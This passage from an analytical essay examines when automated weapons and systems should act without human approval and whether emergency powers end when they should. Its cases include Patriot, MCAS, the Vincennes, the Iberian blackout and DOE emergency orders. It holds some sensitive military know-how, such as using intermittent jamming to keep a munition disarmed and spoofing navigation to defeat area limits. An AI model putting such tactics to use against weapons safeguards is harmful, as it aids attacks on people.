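A budget for each machine may also allow too much when many machines act together. If 50 drones may each make two strikes, their commander has authorized 100 strikes, possibly all on one village. Bucci and colleagues warn about the same problem when an agent combines several permissions to do more than any one of them was meant to allow. A shared counter would solve it, but only while the drones have a working link. Without one, the commander has to divide the total among them before launch, and some drones will then run out while others have strikes left.

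Limits on area depend on the machine's ability to determine its position. The battery stands still and can measure a target's distance with its own radar. A drone usually relies on satellite navigation, and an enemy who fakes those signals can make it calculate that it is inside its permitted area when it is outside. The drone can also estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows as it flies. A careful designer would shrink the permitted area as the error grows, so that a drone whose position might be wrong by 400 metres stays at least 400 metres inside the boundary.

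Limits on target type work best when a physical measurement defines the type, such as the radar signal that some missiles follow to a transmitter. The Red Cross cares most about limits that protect people, and no such measurement defines those.

### Withdrawing permission quickly and restoring it slowly

When a machine loses permission because its link fails or its sensors become unreliable, the link or sensors often recover a moment later. In another 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argues that designers have paid too little attention to how the machine then regains permission. He would withdraw permission at once but restore it slowly.

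He describes a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and dives on a target. Its link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke or decoys confuse its sensors, so its software correctly withdraws permission to attack. Then the link returns for a few seconds. If the software restores permission as soon as one reading looks good, the munition may attack after half a minute of bad data and only a moment of good data.

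When readings hover around a threshold, permission can switch on and off repeatedly, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Thermostats avoid the same problem by using two thresholds, for example turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The problem is worse for a weapon because an enemy could use short bursts of jamming to control when the munition regains permission, perhaps just as a decoy or a bus comes into view.

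Under Oktenli's proposal, the munition would regain permission only after good evidence had persisted for some time, independent sensors had confirmed it, or an operator had given fresh approval. The restored permission would apply only to the evidence on which it was based. If the target track or the software version changed before the shot, the munition would have to qualify again. Testers would attack the recovery rule as well as the sensors, and record what the munition was permitted to do at each moment.

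One objection is that an enemy will jam continuously to create a sanctuary where the weapon may not attack. Oktenli replies that leaving permission to attack in place does not defeat the jamming and "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He would have commanders decide beforehand what a weapon may still do when conditions are bad. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, follow a target, relay data or return to a safe area. It might still be allowed to attack certain types of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

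That reply shrinks the sanctuary but does not remove it. A truck that a munition may follow but not attack is safe from that munition while the jamming lasts. The jammer is more exposed because it has to transmit, and some missiles have long been able to home on a jamming signal. A commander could keep jammers on the list of permitted targets when everything else comes off it, but an enemy might then park one beside a hospital.

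Slow recovery can also make the sanctuary easier to maintain. Suppose a munition needs 30 seconds of good evidence before it regains permission. An enemy who jams it for one second in every 30 can keep it disarmed indefinitely while transmitting about 3% of the time. Oktenli argues against fast recovery because intermittent jamming can take fewer resources and be harder to locate than continuous jamming, but this also counts against slow recovery. Confirmation from sensors unaffected by the jamming would help. Without it, the designer has to accept that an enemy can either provoke the weapon or disarm it.

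The choice should depend on the weapon, as Oktenli accepts. A munition near civilians should recover slowly, because a missed attack usually does less harm than a wrong one. The battery at the power station might recover within a second or two for targets diving at it, because it has so little time during a raid.

The evidence that such a system works is still thin. *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, a research summary by Oktenli addressed to DARPA, describes a design that combines sensor readings into a trust score between 0 and 1. The score determines one of four levels of authority for a small rover: full speed, half speed, quarter speed with an instruction to return home, or motors off. The rover moves up a level only after the score has stayed high for a while. Over 350 simulated runs, 3.4% of the rover's actions were unsafe, compared with 42.3% for a system with a single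 threshold.

Those are large differences, but Oktenli has filed provisional patents on the design and so has an interest in its success. He proposes 75 runs with a real rover that costs $484 in parts, and would count the transfer from simulation to reality as successful if the unsafe rate rose no more than threefold. An action counts as unsafe if it exceeds the speed or turning limit for the rover's current level, so hitting a wall at a permitted speed would not count. The tests would therefore check whether the rover keeps to its limits, but whether those limits are the right ones would still need to be established.

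### Auto GCAS and MCAS

Two aircraft systems give better evidence, because people's lives have depended on them. Both take control from a pilot without the pilot's approval. One has saved pilots, and the other contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops a fighter from flying into the ground. The US Air Force began using it on F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory calls it the most notable use of "runtime assurance", in which a simple, trusted system monitors a complicated one, in this case the human pilot, and takes over if it is about to do something dangerous.

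Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It waits until almost the last moment when it can still avoid a crash, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot within a few seconds. The pilot can override it. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 that was diving towards the ground after its student pilot lost consciousness in a steep turn.

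Auto GCAS is acceptable because it waits so long to act. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that disrupted their work by intervening early. By the time Auto GCAS acts, almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely overrules a pilot who knows better. Its authority is also small, because it can only climb away from the ground and then stop. A wrong activation would usually mean a few unpleasant seconds for the pilot, although it could be worse in close formation.

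The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too far, so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. Boeing first planned it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. That version activated only when both the nose angle relative to the airflow and the g-force were high, and it could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees.

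Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds. It raised the maximum movement to 2.5 degrees, about four times the earlier limit, and dropped the g-force condition because low-speed flight doesn't produce high g-forces. A reading from one of the aircraft's two angle sensors was now enough to trigger MCAS.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots trimmed the nose back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. They countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. The limit of 2.5 degrees applied only to each activation, and the pilots' corrections reset the system so that it could activate again, which left the total unlimited. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure on March 10, 2019.

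The pilots could override MCAS by disconnecting the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the Lion Air crew had to diagnose a system they had not heard of while alarms sounded. Stopping MCAS depended on a pilot understanding it, whereas an Auto GCAS activation ends by itself even if the pilot does nothing.

Boeing fixed MCAS largely by giving it better limits. The system now compares both sensors and does not activate if they disagree significantly. It activates only once for each genuine event, and it can move the tail only as far as a pilot can counter by pulling on the controls. US regulators allowed the MAX to fly again with these changes in November 2020. The repair supports building limits into the machine, but Boeing found the right ones only after two crashes.

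The battery would repeat the MCAS mistake if it were allowed six missiles per activation and could activate again whenever an officer intervened. Extending its range from three kilometres to twelve while relying on the same single radar would repeat Boeing's other error. A commander might order either change during a war, and both would look like small adjustments to a system that already worked.

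### Lawful targets and wrong boundaries

Software can apply a limit only after somebody has defined it as something the machine can detect, such as whether an object is within three kilometres. Excessive civilian harm is harder to define this way, because whether harm is excessive depends on the expected military gain, which changes with the battle and which commanders themselves dispute. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 makes the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon responsible for following the law of war. Oktenli agrees that a weapon has no legal authority of its own. He wants lawyers to examine its permissions and recovery rules before anyone uses it. This should catch many bad rules, but lawyers can assess only the situations that somebody has thought of.

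Oktenli's own design still relies on a person for the hardest cases. He rejects slowing autonomy to human speed, but his design would do so for strikes that risk irreversible harm, such as those near protected civilian infrastructure. A human would have to authorize these strikes, and the weapon would abort if authorization did not arrive within a set time. Built-in limits can enforce a requirement for approval, or instructions a commander gave an hour earlier, but they can't determine which of the two a particular target calls for.

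A machine will also enforce a boundary that has been set wrongly. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs struck their assigned coordinates, but intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency, and the databases meant to protect embassies still listed the embassy's old address. An external check against the same databases would not have stopped the strike.

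A small error in a boundary can matter as much as a wrong address. NDTV reports that the Pentagon is investigating a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Whatever caused that strike, a permitted area drawn slightly too wide around such a base would include the school, and every drone with the same map would be allowed to attack it. A checker that compares coordinates would not detect the playground that a pilot might notice.

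## Is there too little time for a person to decide?

The main reason for letting a machine act without approval is that a person would be too slow. Whether that is true in a particular case is partly a matter of arithmetic. A person has time to decide only if

*t*(detect) + *t*(assess) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *t*(harm)

A person has time to decide if noticing a threat, working out what it is, choosing a response and carrying it out take less time than the threat takes to do harm after it comes within sensor range. Removing the person cuts the time for assessment and decision to almost nothing, but there are other ways to meet this condition. Longer-range sensors give more warning, several people can assess several threats at once, and officers can settle the rules beforehand so that there is less to decide.

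### A missile 25 kilometres away

If a ship's radar picks up a missile at 25 kilometres, the missile will arrive in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds if it flies at 900.

The crew can't use all of that time, because the radar and the interceptor take up some of it. Suppose the radar takes five seconds to establish a track, the ship must hit the missile at least five kilometres away, and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second. The interceptor must therefore launch almost six seconds before the missile reaches that distance. That leaves the crew about 56 seconds to assess, decide and fire against the slower missile, and about 12 against the faster one.

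A cautious captain would also want time for a second shot. If the crew needs three seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed, it must launch that interceptor within about 45 seconds of detecting the slower missile. Against the faster missile, it would have to launch the first interceptor about half a second before the radar detected the missile. An automated system couldn't do that either, so the ship must fire two interceptors together or accept a single chance.

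An airborne radar that spotted the faster missile at 50 kilometres would give the crew about 39 seconds instead of 12. The Aegis crew that Scharre watched in a simulator needed well under a minute for a manual shot, so a similar crew could probably deal with one slow missile, and perhaps with one fast missile seen early. Twelve seconds is probably too short, especially if several missiles arrive together.

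### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, requires an operator to approve each shot in semi-automatic mode but only to supervise in automatic mode.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, and the pilot bombed the Patriot's radar. The US Army reported no deaths or injuries in that case.

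The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

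Most of what went wrong had happened before that minute began. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that an aircraft descending to land could meet them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had limited information about the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the two identification systems that could have marked an aircraft as friendly. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew was not warned about. US Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004), so the rules allowed the mistake.

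Commanders then wanted a second look before any shot. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody readied a launcher. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how this safeguard failed. He was a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. He either did not know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and instead found a US Navy F/A-18. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died on April 2, according to The Register (2004).

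Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army, which cut its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War while trusting the automatic mode more. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. A general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

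The Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' operations, responded by forbidding them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively removed Patriot from the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The episode supports automatic firing at ballistic missiles but not at aircraft, yet the same switch had also controlled how the batteries responded when a false missile track appeared near a real aircraft.

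### How often an alarm is right

Suppose one in 10,000 objects on a radar is an attack, and an alarm detects 99% of attacks but also goes off for 0.1% of harmless objects. Among a million objects, there will be 100 attacks, and the alarm will detect 99 of them. It will also go off for about 1,000 harmless objects. So only 99 of about 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, will be real.

Responding faster does nothing to improve that figure. Two changes to the trigger would.

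| Trigger, per million objects | Attacks | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm, ordinary conditions | 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent alarms must agree | 100 | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| One alarm during a raid, when one object in ten is hostile | 100,000 | 99,000 | 900 | 99% |

The trigger therefore matters as much as speed. If a battery fires on a single alarm, its alarms might almost always be correct during a raid but almost always false an hour later, even with the same radar and software. This is another reason to end the battery's authority when the raid ends.

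A second alarm helps this much only if it fails for different reasons from the first. In the Tornado's case, the lack of a transponder signal was one of the software's criteria for a hostile missile. The crew also checked for a signal and got none, so the same fault made both checks fail.

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights in Iraq and nine engagements of ballistic missiles. At those numbers, the alarm in the example would produce about 41 false alarms and nine real ones. Patriot did much better, with two friendly aircraft shot down, but flights are a crude measure because some never came near a battery while others passed several. The board thought that Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to happen at some point. It expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at once, but still called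 for operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions.

### The Vincennes

People rather than software made the mistake when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and they had more time than the Patriot crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, used the ship's data tapes to establish that seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detecting the airliner and deciding to fire. The captain learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before the decision. But he was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time, and a general who reviewed the investigation estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

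The Aegis system correctly measured the airliner climbing past 12,000 feet, but several of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The officer who passed those reports to the captain could have checked them on the console in front of him, but he relied on colleagues who were by then shouting. Medical specialists suggested that once the crew had decided the aircraft was a fighter, they may have rejected information that did not fit. Earlier, one officer had said that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain had raised a hand to acknowledge him.

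Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. That gives some support to Scharre's belief that an automatic system with good rules would have spared the airliner, but the outcome depends on the rules. Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. If its rule had been to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings, it would have shot down the airliner too. The pilot may well have been unaware that the warnings were for him. The US Naval Institute notes that only one of them was clear enough, and that the frigate USS Sides sent it 40 seconds before the launch.

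The captain of the Sides watched the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship and he was not fighting gunboats. Still, he reached the right answer in the same few minutes, partly because it was emitting no fighter radar and earlier flights had behaved similarly.

It is uncertain whether better information would have changed the mind of the Vincennes's captain. The reviewing general thought the false report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it unlikely to have decided the matter. Both described a crew that had too much to attend to. The captain had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and left that officer's usual post to an inexperienced one, which removed a double check. The captain's large screens could not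 show altitude. More staff and a better display would have helped the crew even within the same seven minutes.

### Two blackouts

Operators of an electricity network can have hours to prevent a collapse but only seconds to stop one once it starts. On August 14, 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada. Investigators found that it had been manageable for about three and a half hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Operators at FirstEnergy, the local utility, still had an hour after losing their first major line at about 3:05 p.m., and they might have saved the rest of the network by disconnecting customers around Cleveland and Akron. The failures began to cascade at 4:06 p.m. and spread across the region within seven minutes.

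FirstEnergy's operators missed their chance to act because they didn't know they had a problem. Their alarm system had failed, the company had no procedures to make sure they knew about the failure, and they had no backup to show them the state of the network. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* also cites an industry rule that gives operators 30 minutes after one failure to prepare the network for the next. That is ample time to decide to cut off a district, provided someone has noticed the first failure. Once the cascade began, only automatic equipment could act fast enough, and FirstEnergy lacked an adequate automatic scheme around Cleveland and Akron for shedding load when the voltage fell.

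Spain had automatic load shedding when its network collapsed on April 28, 2025, and brought down Portugal's. The relays worked, but the voltage was too high rather than too low. The timeline below comes mainly from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

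| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, load shedding operates, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
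| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The power stations had been absorbing reactive power, a part of alternating current that does no useful work but affects the voltage, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and set off the next. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the expert panel, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That was 21 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected, too soon for an operator to diagnose a kind of collapse that had never happened in Europe.

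Load shedding operated within about a second of that point, but it was the wrong response. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that it raised the voltage further, because the disconnected customers stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines carried less current. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, said that its defence systems had activated as planned but could not isolate an incident of this nature. An automatic system can act in time and still make an emergency worse if its designers prepared it for a different kind of emergency.

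Spain's shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, might have helped, but operators had to switch them on. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and the operators could not add the rest in time. They had disconnected some of the reactors minutes earlier, when the voltage was low. The expert panel recommended automatic control, and there is a strong case for removing a person from this step.

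But the shortage of time at 12:33 also came from earlier decisions that people had made without time pressure. A generator became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it, according to the research institute EPRI, which left the lowest number of voltage-controlling units scheduled on any day in 2025. After the network began to oscillate at 12:03, operators asked for more plants to start, but the quickest needed about 90 minutes, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). pv magazine reported that operators also could not see in real time the gap between the reactive power the network needed and the amount generators supplied. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves could have prevented the cascade.

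### A compulsory pause

ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes a law that would guarantee people at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft. It would exclude systems that stop incoming munitions, such as those that protect a tank from rockets within milliseconds, and commanders could waive it for operational need.

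The figure comes largely from studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form a minimal understanding of the road, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. But a driver already knows what a road looks like and usually has to work out only where the other cars are. An officer judging whether a truck belongs to the enemy may need information that is not on the screen.

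ARI also cites the Tornado, saying that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The British inquiry's figure of about a minute to decide is more reliable, because its investigators had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. By that figure, the crew had twelve times the proposed minimum and still fired. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its path was about to change and the software would have detected the change. A pause is useful when new information will arrive during it, or when somebody is free to look for some. The standby order after the Tornado was also a kind of compulsory pause, and it failed because the officer who ended it did not know what would happen next.

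*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported similar doubts from witnesses at a congressional hearing in September, who said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. At five seconds per target, one person would also need more than eight minutes to review a list of 100 targets, and would probably lose focus sooner.

The main objection, which ARI acknowledges, is that an adversary without such a rule would exploit the delay. For many attacks the delay hardly matters. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 83 metres in five seconds, and a drone can usually follow it. But if two armed drones detect each other at the same moment, the one that must wait five seconds will probably lose. The waiver would cover that case, but an army whose enemy fires without delay could describe almost any encounter between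 machines as urgent, and the rule might then rarely apply.

The rule would therefore be most useful if the law limited the waiver to strikes on drones and other uncrewed weapons, much as lawmakers could narrow the exemptions for missile defence. An adversary gains little from a five-second pause before a strike on a building, and the pause might give a reviewer time to notice that the building is a school.

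### Where time really runs out

Some emergencies leave no time for a person to decide, however well the owner prepares. They include a short circuit on a power line, the last seconds of a cascading blackout, a rocket fired at a vehicle from nearby, and a fast missile that first appears close to a ship. Hawley, although a critic of Patriot, adds a mass ballistic missile attack, which could overwhelm operators who tried to control each shot. In these cases the owner has to decide beforehand what the machine will do, and should spend most of the effort on getting that decision right.

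Elsewhere, more people or equipment may end the shortage of time. At the power station, one officer facing ten drones has less than eleven seconds for each, but five officers would have 54. With a hundred drones, the same five officers would have only about five seconds for each. Cameras placed further out would give the officers more time. An owner may reasonably decide that five officers cost too much, particularly if no drones come on most nights. But anyone asked to grant the battery emergency authority should know that the owner chose the shortage, and what ending it would cost.

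A shortage can also be temporary. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was working largely on its own because its communications equipment had not arrived. That might have justified giving the crew wider authority to fire for a few days, but only until the equipment was unpacked.

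## Do emergency powers end when they should?

Giving an isolated crew wider authority for a few days makes sense only if that authority ends once the crew's equipment works. Governments and hospitals have granted similar exceptions for decades, and some have kept records good enough to show whether the exceptions ended. The records cover officials, commanders and hospital staff rather than machines, but people in similar posts would decide whether a machine's authority continues.

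### Power plants past their closing dates

The US energy secretary's emergency orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act provide the clearest record, because each order is public and has an end date. Since May 2025 the secretary has used them to keep seven power plants available past their planned closure, for about 90 days at a time. Most of the dates below come from the Department of Energy's *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025) and *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), and from a log in POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026).

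| Plant | First order | Orders so far | Latest order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | May 23, 2025 | 7 | February 12, 2027 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | May 30, 2025 | 7 | February 18, 2027 |
| Centralia, Washington | December 16, 2025 | 4 | December 11, 2026 |
| Schahfer, Indiana | December 23, 2025 | 4 | December 18, 2026 |
| Culley, Indiana | December 23, 2025 | 4 | December 18, 2026 |
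| Craig, Colorado | December 30, 2025 | 4 | December 25, 2026 |
| Stanton, Florida | June 4, 2026 | 3 | February 2027 |

That makes 33 orders, 26 of them renewals. By December 5, 2026, the department had let none of the seven series lapse. It renewed Eddystone's order on November 20, according to EconoTimes' *Energy Department keeps Pennsylvania power units available through winter* (2026), and Stanton's on November 30, as it announced in *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026). It issued both renewals on the last day of the previous order.

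The record of 26 renewals out of 26 is weaker evidence than it seems, because one administration made them all under one policy. An executive order of April 2025 had directed the department to keep critical plants on the grid. The renewals are therefore closer to a single decision repeated every 90 days than to 26 separate judgements that an emergency continued.

The same department has let other emergency orders end. The Congressional Research Service report *Federal Power Act* (2026) lists 12 heat waves and winter storms between May 2025 and October 1, 2026 that led to orders. The department extended its orders for only three of them. The largest, Winter Storm Fern in January 2026, led to 20 orders, five of them extensions, and the last ended three weeks after the first began.

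Grid operators and utilities had applied for the weather orders and had to apply again to extend them. They had little reason to do so once the weather changed. In the plant-closure cases, the grid operators do not appear to have asked for the orders, according to the Congressional Research Service. The department acted on its own, largely on forecasts of electricity shortages. Those forecasts cover the coming years, so the reason for the orders can last much longer than a heat wave.

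An emergency order for the Wagner power plant in Maryland shows how narrow an exception can be even when it can be renewed. One of the plant's units may burn oil for no more than 438 hours a year, and PJM, the regional grid operator, asked for permission to exceed that limit. According to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Renews Emergency Order for Wagner Unit 4 Through Dec. 31* (2026), the order mainly allows this in specified grid emergencies. The unit must return to its limit when the emergency ends, and PJM must report each run over the limit on the next business day. The 2025 order expired on December 31, and the Department of Energy issued no new one until May 2026, probably partly because the unit's allowance of hours resets every January. PJM asked for only 44 days in the latest renewal, which again ends on December 31.

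### Who pays, and what the courts have said

The energy secretary can renew an order at almost no expense, while electricity customers pay for the plants. Consumers Energy, which owns the Campbell coal plant, put the plant's net cost through June 2026 at $259 million, after subtracting $239 million in market revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (2026). That is about $650,000 a day. By October the company's figure had passed $300 million, Martucci (2026) reported in *CMS Energy CEO predicts data center ‘progress’ after midterms*.

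Estimates for the other plants come from opponents of the orders. The Sierra Club puts the total for all of them above $600 million, according to CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open*. *Trump Orders to Keep Florida Coal Plant Running Cost Ratepayers Millions* (Green, 2026) cites an Environmental Defense Fund estimate of $25.6 million for Stanton.

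Energy secretary Chris Wright says that keeping plants like Campbell available has prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell was ever needed to prevent a blackout. POWER reports that the Midwest's grid operator issued alerts on at least 40 of 69 days in the summer of 2025. The grid was evidently under strain, but the alerts don't show that it would have failed without Campbell.

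On September 11, 2026, a federal appeals court struck down the first Campbell order by a vote of 3-0 (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the court defined an emergency under section 202(c) as a risk to the grid that needs an immediate response from the Department of Energy itself, because the responsible state has not acted and will not act in time. A "mere possibility" of a shortage, with no details of when, where or how likely, does not qualify.

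The D.C. Circuit suggested that a decaying nuclear plant could qualify as an emergency even if the outage it threatened was three years away, provided that somebody had to act now and the state would not. The court objected to the Department of Energy's grounds for declaring an emergency, not to long emergencies in themselves, so a stricter time limit would not have met its objection. The department's own 1981 rules had also described an emergency as an "unexpected" shortage, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026).

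The court ruled 476 days after the department issued the 90-day order. By then the department had issued five more, and it issued a seventh in November. CBS News described the seventh order as defying the court, although the judges had struck down only the first. The department asked the court to reconsider, with support from 13 states (Climate Litigation Database, *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*). The court refused on December 4 (Goldberg, 2026, *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*). The Supreme Court could still take the case.

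A short time limit can keep courts from reviewing an emergency power, because each order expires before judges rule on it and its replacement has to be challenged separately. A utility also has little reason to resist an order, because the law protects it for complying even if a court later strikes the order down.

If Campbell's present order runs its full term, the plant will have spent 630 days under emergency orders. That would equal the longest earlier case the Congressional Research Service found, in which two coal units in Virginia kept running from June 2017 to March 2019 while a transmission project was built. Unlike Campbell's orders, the Virginia orders had a natural end, because the units would no longer be needed once the project was finished. A Senate bill, S. 4337, would allow the department to delay a closure only if the grid operator asked and nothing else would meet the emergency,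 which would make these orders more like the ones for storms.

### The National Emergencies Act

Congress has tried to end emergencies by giving each one an expiry date. In 1973 a Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still legally in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the powers that rested on them. Under the act, any new emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

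By the end of 2025, presidents had declared about 90 emergencies under the act, and roughly half were still in force. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter froze Iranian government assets ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but later presidents kept renewing the emergency.

Most of the emergencies still in effect support economic sanctions. A 1977 law lets the president freeze foreign assets during a declared emergency, so ending the emergency would normally end the sanctions too. Many members of Congress support those sanctions, and not every old emergency is an abuse. But a president who wants to continue a sanctions policy has to call it an emergency every year, so the yearly notice is weak evidence that anything urgent is happening.

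The act also requires each house of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending an emergency. For more than 40 years neither house held such a vote. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. In March 2025 the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of its session would not count towards the deadline for a vote on the emergency used to justify new tariffs. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden had already planned to end it a month later.

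Expiry has worked better where Congress itself had to renew the power. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave investigators new surveillance powers, some with end dates that it later extended several times. In March 2020, more than 18 years after the attacks, three of these powers lapsed because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on terms. Investigators could still use them in cases already under way. Under the National Emergencies Act, such a disagreement leaves the president's emergency in place.

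### Eisenhower's advance instructions

Some emergency authorities have a trigger but no expiry date. In May 1957 President Eisenhower authorized certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. The commanders could act in response to an attack on the United States, and in some circumstances on its forces abroad, if there was clearly no time to get a decision from the president or his successor. The purpose was to ensure that a surprise attack on Washington could not prevent retaliation.

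The instructions stayed in force after the president who issued them left office. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, John F. Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war. Kennedy kept the arrangement, and Lyndon Johnson approved a revised version in 1964.

In October 1968 Johnson's advisers proposed changing a part of the instructions that they considered dangerous. If the president was dead or missing after an attack, the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack had been conventional or accidental. Johnson approved a version that allowed a limited response and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Some form of advance authority apparently survived into the 1980s, although the public record is thin.

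The danger that justified this authority, a surprise attack that killed the president, remained throughout the Cold War, so this history doesn't show that the authority lasted too long. No commander used it, so nobody knows whether its trigger would have worked. But a new president inherited the instructions without having to sign anything, and secrecy kept most of Congress and the public from questioning them. A yearly expiry would at least have required someone to reread the instructions, including the part about China.

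### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Hospitals use emergency exceptions far more often than presidents do. A hospital's software normally shows a patient's record only to the staff treating that patient. But an unconscious patient may need care from a doctor who doesn't have permission to see the record, and refusing access could be fatal. Many systems therefore let staff "break the glass". The doctor sees a warning, enters a reason and gets the record at once, and the software logs the access for later review.

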